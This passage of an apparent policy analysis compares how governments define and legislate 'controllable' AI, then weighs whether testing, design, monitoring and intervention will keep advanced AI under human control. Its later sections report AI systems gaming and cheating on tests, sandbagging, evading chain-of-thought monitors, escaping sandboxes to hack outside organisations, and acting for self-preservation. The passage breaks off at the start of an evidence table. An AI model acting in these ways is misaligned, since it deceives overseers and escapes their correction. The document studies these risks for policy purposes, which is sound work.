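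The definition's main weakness is its breadth. A deadlocked parliament and a student stuck on homework have both lost some control in this sense, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses are not new. A regulator who wants to know whether a company can shut down a dangerous model needs a narrower definition. But the broad definition covers the danger that people may keep a working off switch and still be unable to get what they want, which a narrower one would miss.

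### Three hard cases

The five senses come apart most clearly when a country has some kinds of control and not others.

| Kind of control | Domestic model that resists correction | Model that hospitals and power grids depend on | Reliable model run by a foreign company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Lost | Exists, but hard to use | The company has it |
| Reliability | Could be high or low | Probably high | High |
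| State control | Over the company, but not the model | Usually intact | Weak |
| Sovereignty | Intact | Depends on the supplier | Lost |
| Society's power to steer | In danger | Reduced | Reduced |

Suppose a South Korean company builds a model on Korean chips in Korean data centres, and the model finds ways around every attempt to correct it. The country has full-stack sovereignty, and the government can summon the company's directors. Neither helps, because the directors can't carry out an order to fix the model.

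FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a milder incident involving an American company, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used unsanctioned message boards to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. American ownership did not prevent this. However, the agents acted outside their instructions, which is different from resisting people who were trying to stop them.

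The second case is a model that its operator can switch off at any time, but that hospitals use to schedule operations and power companies use to balance the grid. The off switch works, but nobody dares to use it because the disruption would be too great. Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system *can* do and what it *will* do, and this switch belongs only to the first category. They also warn that an organisation may keep an AI system that no longer suits its goals because replacing it would cost too much.

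The payments company Klarna shows how an organisation can back out of relying on AI. In 2024 it reported that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. It cut staff, later admitted it had gone too far, and started hiring again. A hospital would find this harder, since it can't train a surgeon in a few weeks, and its remaining staff may be out of practice. In one study that Chin and colleagues cite, doctors who had continuously used AI during colonoscopies became worse at finding precancerous growths. Switching suppliers may not help either. Three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces in 2025, so a hospital's backup could easily fail along with its main system.

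Hospitals already test their emergency generators. A health ministry could similarly ask hospitals to work for a day without AI, and the result would reveal more about operational control than a certificate that the off switch works.

In the third case, a foreign company runs a model that works as intended. An engineer would call the model controllable because the company can correct it and stop it, but the buyer's government might disagree, since it doesn't hold that control itself. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. Chatham House reports that even American allies increasingly worry about this, and that a Canadian government white paper warned in November 2025 of the risk to data stored in Canada.

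One way for a government to reduce its reliance on foreign AI companies is to run an open model domestically, such as Apertus, Switzerland's fully open public model. But the maker of a downloadable model can't recall every copy. Each user can switch off their own copy, which is enough if a fault affects only that user but doesn't stop other people from using the model for attacks. A government that wants more sovereignty may therefore have to accept less operational control, and a strategy that promises "control" without saying which kind leaves this trade-off unstated.

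### How one promise passes for another

If the United States and China signed a statement that AI must remain "safe and controllable", people could in good faith interpret the agreement differently. An AI safety researcher in London might conclude that both governments had promised to build off switches that work. A Chinese procurement official could keep the promise by replacing foreign chips, and a Chinese internet regulator could keep it by registering more chatbots. An American trade official might prepare for another dispute about market access.

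Chinese officials sometimes do use "controllable" to mean control over AI itself, as Hong's explanation of the revised framework shows. Readers who have learned to associate the word with censorship or protectionism may make the opposite mistake of assuming it never has this meaning.

The same thing can happen within one language. A Canadian who fears AI may feel reassured when the government promises "sovereign control", although that promise is only about foreign ownership.

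The measures that accompany a promise of controllable AI are usually a better guide to what "controllable" means than the wording of the promise. A duty to register a chatbot protects state control, and a list of approved chips mostly protects sovereignty. A test on unfamiliar data checks reliability, and a shutdown drill checks operational control. An analyst can also ask what event would force the drafters to admit that they had lost control. If the answer is a foreign export ban, they were promising sovereignty.

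Proposed measures don't always clarify what "controllable" means. At Wuzhen, the officials wanted legal "red lines and high lines", ethics guidelines and technical standards to keep AI controllable. These could serve any of the five senses, so outsiders would need to see the actual rules to tell which one the officials meant.

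## What strategies and laws say about keeping AI under control

Until at least 2023, the American, Chinese and European governments all treated the risks of AI as things that experts can identify in advance and then manage, according to a study of 31 of their policy documents (Schmid, Pham and Ferl, 2024, *Trust in artificial intelligence*). When the drafters admitted a limitation of the technology, they often described it as a problem that more research would solve.

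### A shared picture of manageable risk

Schmid and colleagues started from the OECD's overview of AI policies and collected documents that executive offices and ministries had published since 2015. They kept those that other scholars and think tanks treat as most influential. This left 11 Chinese, 9 EU and 11 American documents, including China's 2017 AI plan, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. Two researchers sorted the passages under two broad headings: how people and AI interact, and what future the government envisions.

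Each researcher coded half the documents, and they discussed unclear cases afterwards. The study therefore can't measure how often two readers would agree on the same passage. Many of the Chinese quotations come from a report by an institute at Tsinghua University, and many of the American ones come from the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body, so these texts are not quite government policy.

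Still, the quotations support the main finding fairly well. In 2020 the White House wrote of "technical hurdles that require more R&D", and warned that avoiding AI because of potential harms could be just as problematic as using it. The Tsinghua report describes AI as a "super assistant" that makes people smarter without replacing them, which implies that AI will do what its users want.

The three governments differed over how to make AI trustworthy. Chinese drafters concentrated on technical flaws that make systems fragile or unpredictable, and tied ethics closely to security. American drafters relied on testing, training and explanations that help operators understand a system's decisions. They were also keener than the others on "human-machine teaming", which treats AI more as a colleague than a tool. EU drafters listed the most risks, including manipulation and deception, and according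 to Schmid and colleagues, only the EU stressed human control and oversight as a remedy. This may overstate the difference, because the Pentagon's directive requires that people be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.

The EU's expert group on AI came closest to doubting that the risks were manageable. In 2019 it conceded that nobody can always explain why a model produced a particular output. For such cases it recommended other safeguards, such as records that let an auditor trace what the system did. RAND's planners would recognise this as a fallback, because the experts had considered what to do if explanation failed.

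The newest document in the study dates from 2023, before the AI Act became law. Several governments have since written much more directly about losing control of AI.

### The United States

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is mainly a plan for winning a race against other countries, but in a passage on research it acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Frontier systems are the most advanced general-purpose ones. The plan adds that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a specific output, and that this makes it hard to predict what a given system will do.

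They propose that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), "AI control systems", and robustness against attack. The same subjects would get priority in the government's next research plan, and academics would test AI systems for weaknesses at a hackathon.

The drafters' reason is that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. They say research breakthroughs would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. Bacchi's first question is what problem a policy implies. Here, the problem is clearly that poor understanding holds back adoption, much as public distrust does in Canada's strategy. The drafters do not name loss of control as a danger.

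The research programme doesn't depend on AI being controllable, since the case for studying frontier models would be stronger if nobody could reliably control them. The plan's adoption measures do depend on it, but two of them aren't conditional on DARPA's research succeeding. The White House wants all federal employees whose work could benefit from frontier language models to have access to them. It also wants the Pentagon to list tasks for automation and, once AI can do one of them, to "permanently transition" that work to AI as quickly as practicable.

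If a military office hands its logistics to AI for good, it needs to be able to correct the system years later, or else keep people who remember how to do the job. The instruction to automate "permanently" mentions neither, but it makes sense only if correcting the system will remain possible or returning to the old way will remain easy.

The drafters do have a partial fallback. In safety-critical uses, they want AI systems that can detect changes in their own performance and raise an alarm about attacks. They also want the government to prepare for AI incidents by revising its cybersecurity playbooks and equipping response teams. These measures are better suited to systems that break down or are tampered with than to systems that competently do things their operators never wanted, although the drafters also promise to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks".

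The testing plans have a similar gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, is supposed to test frontier systems for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The phrase "backdoors and other malicious behavior" appears in the discussion of AI made by adversaries, but the test-environment incidents that companies have disclosed involved American models.

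The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, has even less on keeping AI under control. It uses the word "control" only when recommending that parents be able to control their children's digital lives. Its one recommendation about frontier models appears between proposals on scams against the elderly and grants for small businesses. It calls on Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what these models can do, and that they make plans to deal with any concerns, partly by consulting the developers.

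An agency could follow this advice fully and still lack the power to make a company stop training a dangerous model. The White House does not ask Congress for that power. It recommends against creating a new federal body to regulate AI, and prefers to rely on existing regulators with expertise in their sectors and on industry-led standards. This could work for a program that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator knows what such a program should do, but a general-purpose model in training does not yet belong to any sector.

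The White House also wants to bar the states from regulating AI development, arguing that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and security. This is a reasonable argument for federal rules, but without federal rules on development, the bar would leave developers to regulate themselves while national security agencies watch. The agencies may have emergency powers, but the recommendations don't rely on them. Six months later, the administration turned to a voluntary accord with the companies.

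The US government had already lost one source of warning about very large models. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Indian think tank Takshashila, points out that President Trump's repeal of a Biden executive order ended disclosure requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An agency that has to understand frontier models must now learn about them some other way, for instance from companies that volunteer information.

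### California

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is the kind of state law that the White House wants to prevent. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These include a model evading the control of its developer or user, a danger that the federal texts leave out. The framework must also cover risks from models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that such a model gets around the company's oversight.

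The legislature set a high threshold for "catastrophic". A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. These include loss of control that kills or injures somebody and, in some circumstances, a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring.

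California's rule on reporting deception works best against models that deceive badly, because a company can report only the deception it detects. A company whose model deceives very skillfully might have nothing to report. Lawmakers also let each company largely decide what its framework contains, though the company must then follow it. The law is based on the assumption that developers know how to keep AI under control and mainly need a push to write down how they do it.

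### The European Union

EU law goes further than American law, although the AI Act itself says little about control of general-purpose models. The Act imposes extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

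That list does not include loss of control. It comes up in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, one of the paragraphs at the front of the Act that help interpret the law but create no duties. There the legislators note that "international approaches" have identified a need to watch for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They word this carefully, as a concern that others have raised.

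The legal definition of systemic risk also makes the duty to prevent harm depend on someone being able to imagine the harm first. The European Union's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* says that a systemic risk must come from a model's high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". A danger that nobody could reasonably foresee would count only if the model was already widespread or the damage had begun. Most laws on dangerous products work this way, since it is hard to punish a company for missing a danger that nobody could have foreseen.

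The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Article 14 and the other high-risk rules, so for now these duties make up most of the European rules on keeping control of AI.

The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted over nine months. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, publishes the text online as *Safety & Security Chapter*, with a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting.

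The chapter defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That ability is almost exactly operational control. The chapter lists possible causes, such as a model that deceives people, copies itself, seeks power or resists changes to its goals. Every signatory must assess this risk for every model the chapter covers, along with the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

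A company that signs must write scenarios of how people might lose control of its model, then test the model with the best available methods. The tests must minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately doing badly to seem harmless. The company compares the results with capability tiers it defined beforehand, one of which might be the ability to copy itself to an outside server without help. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can do now, and the company must estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached.

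The company may continue only if it finds the risk acceptable with a safety margin. Otherwise, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and reassess the risk. This rule applies to developing a model as well as selling it, so unlike Article 20, it covers models still in testing.

In places the drafters plainly do not trust the model. Their definition of "insider threats", which a company's security has to guard against, includes AI models along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies. It also mentions "model self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of secure storage. No other text in this section treats the model itself as a possible insider threat.

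Even so, the chapter, as presented in the Future of Life Institute's edition, still rests on many premises. One is that companies can measure how close a danger is. For most risks, a company that finds tiers unsuitable may use other criteria. The chapter does not allow this for the four listed risks, presumably to prevent companies from using vague language. A company therefore has to define measurable tiers for loss of control even if nobody knows how to measure it well. The tiers must also be based on what a model can do, and may only "additionally" take into account what it tends to do. This is cautious in one way, because obedience does not count in a model's favor. But it relies on tests that reveal what a model can do even when the model is inclined to hide it.

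The chapter also lets a company do less testing on a new model that is as safe as a "safe reference model". A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication can serve as this reference if the company knows it well and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The drafters needed a starting point, and making every company reassess all its older models would have been expensive, but the rule presumes that people could control the models of mid-2025.

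The remedy is to withdraw the model or shut it down, which people can no longer do once they have lost control of it as the drafters define the term. The procedure can therefore only prevent loss of control, and only if the company notices the danger in time. The drafters anticipated part of this problem by requiring the safety margin to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities and for safeguards that a person or the model subverts. The margin only has to be "appropriate", and the company decides how wide that is.

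Before it releases the model, the company sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. But the experts who chaired the drafting of the code doubted that the office could keep up. In a statement published the same day as the code, they warned that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and recommended a separate unit to follow technical trends.

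### Europe's strategies

The EU's AI strategies, which are separate from its laws, are largely about building and adopting AI. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) assessed these strategies in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, written for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. After reviewing about 300 publications, they judged that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that Europe is not ready for it.

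In 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan also anticipates that the next generation of models could be a leap towards AGI. In response, the Commission plans to build computing centres, open up data, and get more companies to use AI. If the Commission believes this forecast, it is assuming that the new systems will be as easy to control as existing ones, or that the AI Act will address any difficulty in controlling them.

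Negele and colleagues mainly complain that the strategies are too small in scale and that responsibility is scattered across several Commission departments and the member states. The five planned "gigafactories" would have about 500,000 advanced chips between them, while OpenAI alone expected to have well over a million by the end of 2025. The Commission hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI, but only about €7 billion of this is new public money. Negele and colleagues argue that a proper strategy would link economic policy with safety, defence and diplomacy, and ensure that the main institutions share the same assumptions about where AI is going.

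That last demand is good because institutions with different assumptions can each leave a problem to the other. A department that builds computing centres may assume that the AI Office handles safety, while the AI Office lacks the staff to follow what the centres make possible.

The assessment measures preparedness largely by chips, capital, energy, talent and bargaining power. These are sensible measures of whether Europe can compete, but a continent could do well on all of them and still be unable to correct the AI systems it had built. Negele and colleagues discuss the possibility that power shifts to AI systems themselves, but their measures would mostly fail to detect it. They recommend that the Commission's president order a high-level report before adopting far-reaching policies, since Europe may get only a few chances and have little time to correct mistakes.

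### The United Kingdom

The British government raised the subject earlier than most. In its ten-year *National AI Strategy*, published in 2021, it said it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning very capable AI whose aims differ from those of people. It promised to assess such risks and to work on them with researchers and the security services. Such a discussion was unusual in a document meant to promote AI.

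Calling the risk "long-term" assumes that officials have years to assess it. Most people would have accepted that in 2021. But the period in which Negele and colleagues think AGI could plausibly arrive begins before the strategy's ten years are over, so the risk may arise while the strategy is still in force.

The *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the UK government in January 2025, makes 50 recommendations, mostly about computing power, data, skills and adoption. It also asks the government to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which tests frontier models and studies how to make them safe.

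The chairs of the EU drafting group hold the institute up as a model for hiring technical experts, and note that it did so without any "regulation to enforce". British policy has thus invested in people who can recognise a dangerous model, but it leaves open who would stop one. If the institute found that a model was slipping out of control, it would have to persuade the developer to act, or ministers would have to find some other power to use. Persuasion may well work with a cooperative company, and many companies have cooperated so far.

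### China

China's 2017 *New Generation AI Development Plan*, from the State Council, is mostly about catching up and then leading. Schmid and colleagues quote its ambition to "build China's first-mover advantage" and to "seize the initiative" in international competition over science and technology. The plan also calls for AI to be developed in a safe, reliable and controllable way. Given the history of the word "controllable", this doesn't show that the drafters feared losing control of AI.

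Chinese officials have since become much more explicit. The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, already warned that AI might one day acquire resources for itself, copy itself and try to take control from people. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added the principle on preventing loss of control. Concern about losing control of AI is therefore not limited to the West.

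The framework is voluntary, however, and the binding rules on public chatbots serve state control instead. The Chinese government could order a company to shut down a model, probably faster than a European regulator could, but the order would help only if the company could still carry it out. Combining a strong state with voluntary technical guidance therefore rests on the assumption that controlling the developer is enough to control the model.

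In February 2026 Goswami and colleagues predicted, with moderate confidence, that China would formalise a state-led safety framework covering AI systems for as long as they are in use. They also expected tighter rules for chatbots that imitate people.

### India and Canada

Governments outside the big powers have had less reason to write rules for frontier developers, since their countries have few or none. The Indian government relies on self-regulation and voluntary disclosure, as Goswami and colleagues describe it, and is setting up an AI Governance Group and an AI Safety Institute. It puts much of its effort into widening access to AI. By early 2026 it had made 38,000 specialised chips available to Indian developers at subsidised prices, and it is promoting models that work in India's many languages so that AI can help deliver public services.

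Voluntary disclosure assumes that a company will know when something has gone wrong and will want to tell the government. This is a small assumption for an Indian start-up with a translation app, but a much bigger one for a foreign company whose model runs Indian public services, because India has less influence over that company and may hear about a problem last.

Canada's *AI for All* comes closer to assigning someone to watch for problems, since it funds the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Like its British counterpart, the institute can issue warnings. A warning is useful if it comes early enough and the developer, most likely an American company, heeds it.

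The EU's code, published in 2025, defines loss of control and includes a duty to hold back models that fail the assessment. Goswami and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they conclude that every major power chose innovation over accountability that year. Their scoring could not have captured this difference well, because they rate the United States, the EU, China and India from 0 to 10 on transparency, innovation, geopolitics, societal well-being and the capacity to govern, and none of these criteria measures whether people can still stop an AI system.

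### The texts side by side

In the table, "named" means that a strategy or law mentions the danger of people losing control of AI itself. Mentions of control over foreign suppliers or companies don't count.

| Document | Date | Loss of control named? | Main measure that bears on it | Premise left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, *New Generation AI Development Plan* | 2017 | Only asks for "controllable" AI | General call for safe development | Progress and control will go together |
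| UK, *National AI Strategy* | 2021 | Yes, as non-aligned AGI | Assess long-term risks | There are years in which to assess them |
| EU, AI Act | 2024 | Only in a recital | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Someone can foresee the harm |
| EU, Code of Practice | July 2025 | Yes, with a definition | Measurable tiers; proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Tests reveal the danger while the company can still act |
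| US, *America's AI Action Plan* | July 2025 | No | Research on interpretability and control | Agencies can safely adopt AI before the research succeeds |
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Yes, as a principle | Voluntary guidance | Control over developers brings control over models |
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | Yes | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework | Developers will notice a model that evades or deceives them |
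| US, *National Policy Framework* | March 2026 | No | Security agencies able to understand frontier models | Whoever understands a danger will have the power to stop it |

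## Does the case for continued control hold?

No government has published a full argument that people will keep control of advanced AI. The measures in their strategies and laws suggest one, though, and in its strongest form it has five premises:

1. Developers can identify dangerous behaviour before they release a model.
2. Design requirements can prevent most of it.
3. People will notice what gets through.
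4. They will be able and willing to intervene.
5. All this will stay true as AI becomes more capable.

The EU's code of practice makes companies test their models, which is useful only if the tests reveal dangers. The AI Act requires a "stop" button, which helps only if somebody notices a fault and is willing to press the button. The White House plan to hand some military tasks to AI permanently makes sense only if people keep as much control over AI as they have today.

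The argument is stronger than any single premise, because each safeguard can catch failures that the others miss. Suppose that testing misses one dangerous behaviour in ten, that design fails to prevent one in ten of those, and that people overlook one in ten of the rest. Only one in a thousand then gets past all three, so showing that tests sometimes fail does not refute the argument.

But this multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. A model that could tell when people were testing or watching it, and behaved well only then, would get past the testers and the monitors for the same reason. The second safeguard would then add no protection, and one behaviour in a hundred would get through. Much of the dispute about control is over whether a single ability can defeat several safeguards at once.

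### Testing before release

Companies' tests and researchers do identify possible dangers before customers encounter them. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts. In autumn 2026, OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

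However, Bengio and colleagues also found that reliable testing had become harder during 2025. Models had become better at telling a test from real use and at finding loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it had checked for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means, had tried to cheat. It also reported that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked.

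A model that cheats on a test by exploiting a flaw instead of solving the task can look more capable than it is. That error is fairly harmless if it makes a company too careful, but underestimating a model's capabilities is worse. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.

It counts in favour of testing that testers found these problems, and evaluators are now designing tests that are harder to fool. Bengio and colleagues report that, in early results, the new tests have reduced the problem but not eliminated it, and that penalising a model for such behaviour can teach it to hide the behaviour. A good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it was a few years ago, though a bad one is still strong evidence of danger.

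Checking models at release may also be too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge while companies are still developing their models. A company can do all its tests before release, as the argument requires, and still cause harm during the tests.

### Building safety in

Developers can make dangerous behaviour less likely by training a model to refuse harmful requests, giving it standing instructions, limiting what it can access, or running it in an isolated environment (a sandbox). Bengio and colleagues found that it has become harder to get harmful outputs from models, although users still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The researchers recommend using several safeguards together.

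Training is imprecise. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location, which during training looked exactly like learning to fetch the coin. In another experiment, feedback from people made AI systems better at convincing those people that the systems' answers were correct, but the answers didn't improve.

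Standing instructions have a similar weakness. Developers write them in ordinary language (for example, telling a model to avoid content about real public figures), and the model is supposed to follow them in every conversation. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers on such instructions. Some found that stating values explicitly makes unsafe outputs less frequent. Others found that models remained unsafe for certain uses despite explicit safety instructions, or followed general values such as helpfulness more reliably than values users specified.

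Policymakers find these instructions attractive because anyone can read them. A US executive order on "woke AI" and the EU's code of practice both treat them as something to govern. Neumann and colleagues argue that such policies often assume stable control over model behaviour, which the research doesn't consistently support, and that they may create a "false sense of control". An inspector who reads the instructions learns what the developer intended, but still has to test the model to see how it behaves.

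Isolation looks more promising, because a good sandbox contains a model whether or not it follows instructions, but sandboxes have failed too. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had left its isolated environment during a security test, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Anthropic then revealed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*), and it has since put the number of such cases at four.

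AISI had its own incident that summer. During a test of hacking skills, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. Staff had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have, so this wasn't an escape (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

Industry critics blame many of these events on poor security at the companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, July 2026) supports that view, saying that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. One such method is "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task.

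If the critics are right, good design can prevent many failures. But a law can't rely on methods that companies know about and don't use, and Casper and colleagues say that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. The failures happened at two of the leading AI companies and at a government institute that specialises in testing dangerous models. An ordinary firm that installs an agent to handle its invoices will probably be less careful than they were.

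The claim that design prevents "most" dangerous behaviour is hard to verify because nobody counts prevented incidents. It may well be true of today's chatbots, but the events of summer 2026 are a reason to want better evidence for agents with internet access.

### Noticing what gets through

Companies can watch AI agents more closely than employers can watch their staff. They commonly have a second language model review what an agent does and, in many cases, its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. If this monitor detects a plan to do something harmful, it can block the action or alert a person. An agent is "monitorable" to the extent that monitors can detect its misbehavior.

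This advantage is shrinking. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make models monitorable in AISI's tests of unreleased models. They found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One unstated assumption is that models have to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. Without doing so, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the underlying study. Earlier models could manage only problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning misses any reasoning the agent doesn't write down.

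AISI also found that recent models got past a monitor more often than earlier ones in simulations where researchers told them to break out of weak sandboxes. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off still refused to try in 64% of runs. The simulations therefore measured what models can do on request, not how often they would try in ordinary work. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline in its effectiveness will reverse by itself.

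The record of real incidents is mixed as well. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents themselves, so their staff did find out about those. But an outside research lab, Transluce, told the Canadian government that AI agents had tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. ABC News dates the attempts to 28 May and 9 June, and Transluce's warning to 28 September. The attempts apparently failed, and Transluce could not say with confidence whose agents they were.

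A delay of several months matters little if the attack fails, but it would matter more if the damage grew in the meantime or if nobody could undo it. People also can't tell from a list of the incidents they noticed how many they missed. If agents became better at avoiding notice, the list might get shorter, which would look like progress.

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies locked their systems down quickly after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what models can do. That seems right, and it suggests that spending money on better detection would help, because detection is useful against unknown ways out of a sandbox as well as the known ones that a tighter sandbox guards against.

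The premise that *people* will notice is also becoming less accurate. Casper and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, even in safety tests, and that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the results. In practice, a model often does the monitoring and a person has to trust its report. People tend to trust such reports too readily, which is another reason to check the AI monitors.

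### Stepping in

The most favourable evidence for continued control concerns people's ability to intervene. After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and redesigned the tests, and by October 2026 it could resume most of them. OpenAI delayed a release. It also announced a pause in training the day after it disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways.

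Technical evidence also supports this optimism. To survive an attempt to shut it down, an AI system would need somewhere else to run. Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require before renting out computers. Their evidence ends in December 2025, so those tests are worth repeating on newer models.

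Stopping a model that hospitals or power grids depend on, however, is much more disruptive than stopping an experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect how bad a loss of control could be: how critical the systems it works with are, what it can access, and what it is allowed to do. Companies under competitive pressure have a reason to increase all three, since an agent that has to ask before every payment is less useful than one that doesn't.

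Willingness to intervene is harder to judge than ability. If the *New York Times* is right that OpenAI executives dismissed warnings before the hacking, the company had changed by the autumn, when it delayed a model because of its researchers' concerns. Perhaps its managers had learned something, or perhaps warnings are easier to heed after a public embarrassment. In either case, the policy texts rely on people intervening before the first serious incident as well as after it.

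Intervention is also harder with open-weight models, because anyone can download them and their makers can't recall them. Users can also remove the models' safeguards fairly easily. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap persists, open-weight models will match today's most advanced models within about a year. A plan that relies on one company shutting down its model therefore works for only part of the market, and for a limited time.

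### Whether control will last

Some experts think AI systems will never develop the abilities needed to escape control, or that monitoring will catch them if they do. Safety methods are also improving. Researchers are learning to examine the inner workings of models, to use trusted systems to supervise less trusted ones, and to build models that make predictions without pursuing goals. More capable AI could speed up this work, so defenses against misbehaving agents would improve along with the agents.

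The assessments have so far become more pessimistic. In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described only "modest advancement" towards the abilities that could undermine control. In December 2025, the British government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. By July 2026, Casper and colleagues were calling such behaviour "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". AISI had its own incident soon afterwards. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

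Part of this trend may come from testers looking harder. There are also many more agents at work than in 2025, so incidents would probably rise even if each agent behaved as well as before. The trend also isn't perfectly smooth. The newest model in AISI's December study got past the monitor less often than Claude Mythos 5.2, though more often than older models.

A more general reason to doubt that control will last is that the abilities that make agents useful often also weaken the safeguards. Understanding its situation helps an agent do its job, but also helps it recognise a test. A model that can solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning is cheaper to run but harder to monitor. Testing and monitoring are therefore more likely to fail together, in which case the reassuring figure of one in a thousand no longer applies.

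Developers don't have to accept this trade. They could, for example, keep a model's reasoning readable even if that made the model slower. In May 2026, AISI warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode "without effective intervention", which implies that intervention could help. The premise is therefore best understood as a conditional one, that control will last if companies and governments put enough effort into keeping it. A strategy that funds this effort has some basis for assuming success, but one that funds only adoption depends on others to make the effort.

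### How good is the evidence of danger?

A sceptic may argue that weak safeguards hardly matter if there is little to guard against. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses the literature on how AI might escape control to identify eight properties that a dangerous system would need. It then grades 19 studies that looked for these properties in real models.

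Three researchers independently assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result was likely to hold outside the laboratory. They rated each point as reasonable, a reason for caution, or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. One "insufficient" rating made the study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, two or more "reasonable" ratings made the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study had found against it. The remaining studies counted as weak evidence for or against the property.

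Two studies found that models sometimes act to preserve themselves. But one of them used scenarios designed so that harmful action was the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal. The model may have been acting to survive, or only to complete its task.

Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in all.

| Property | Meaning | Assessments | Overall judgement |
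|---|---|---|---|
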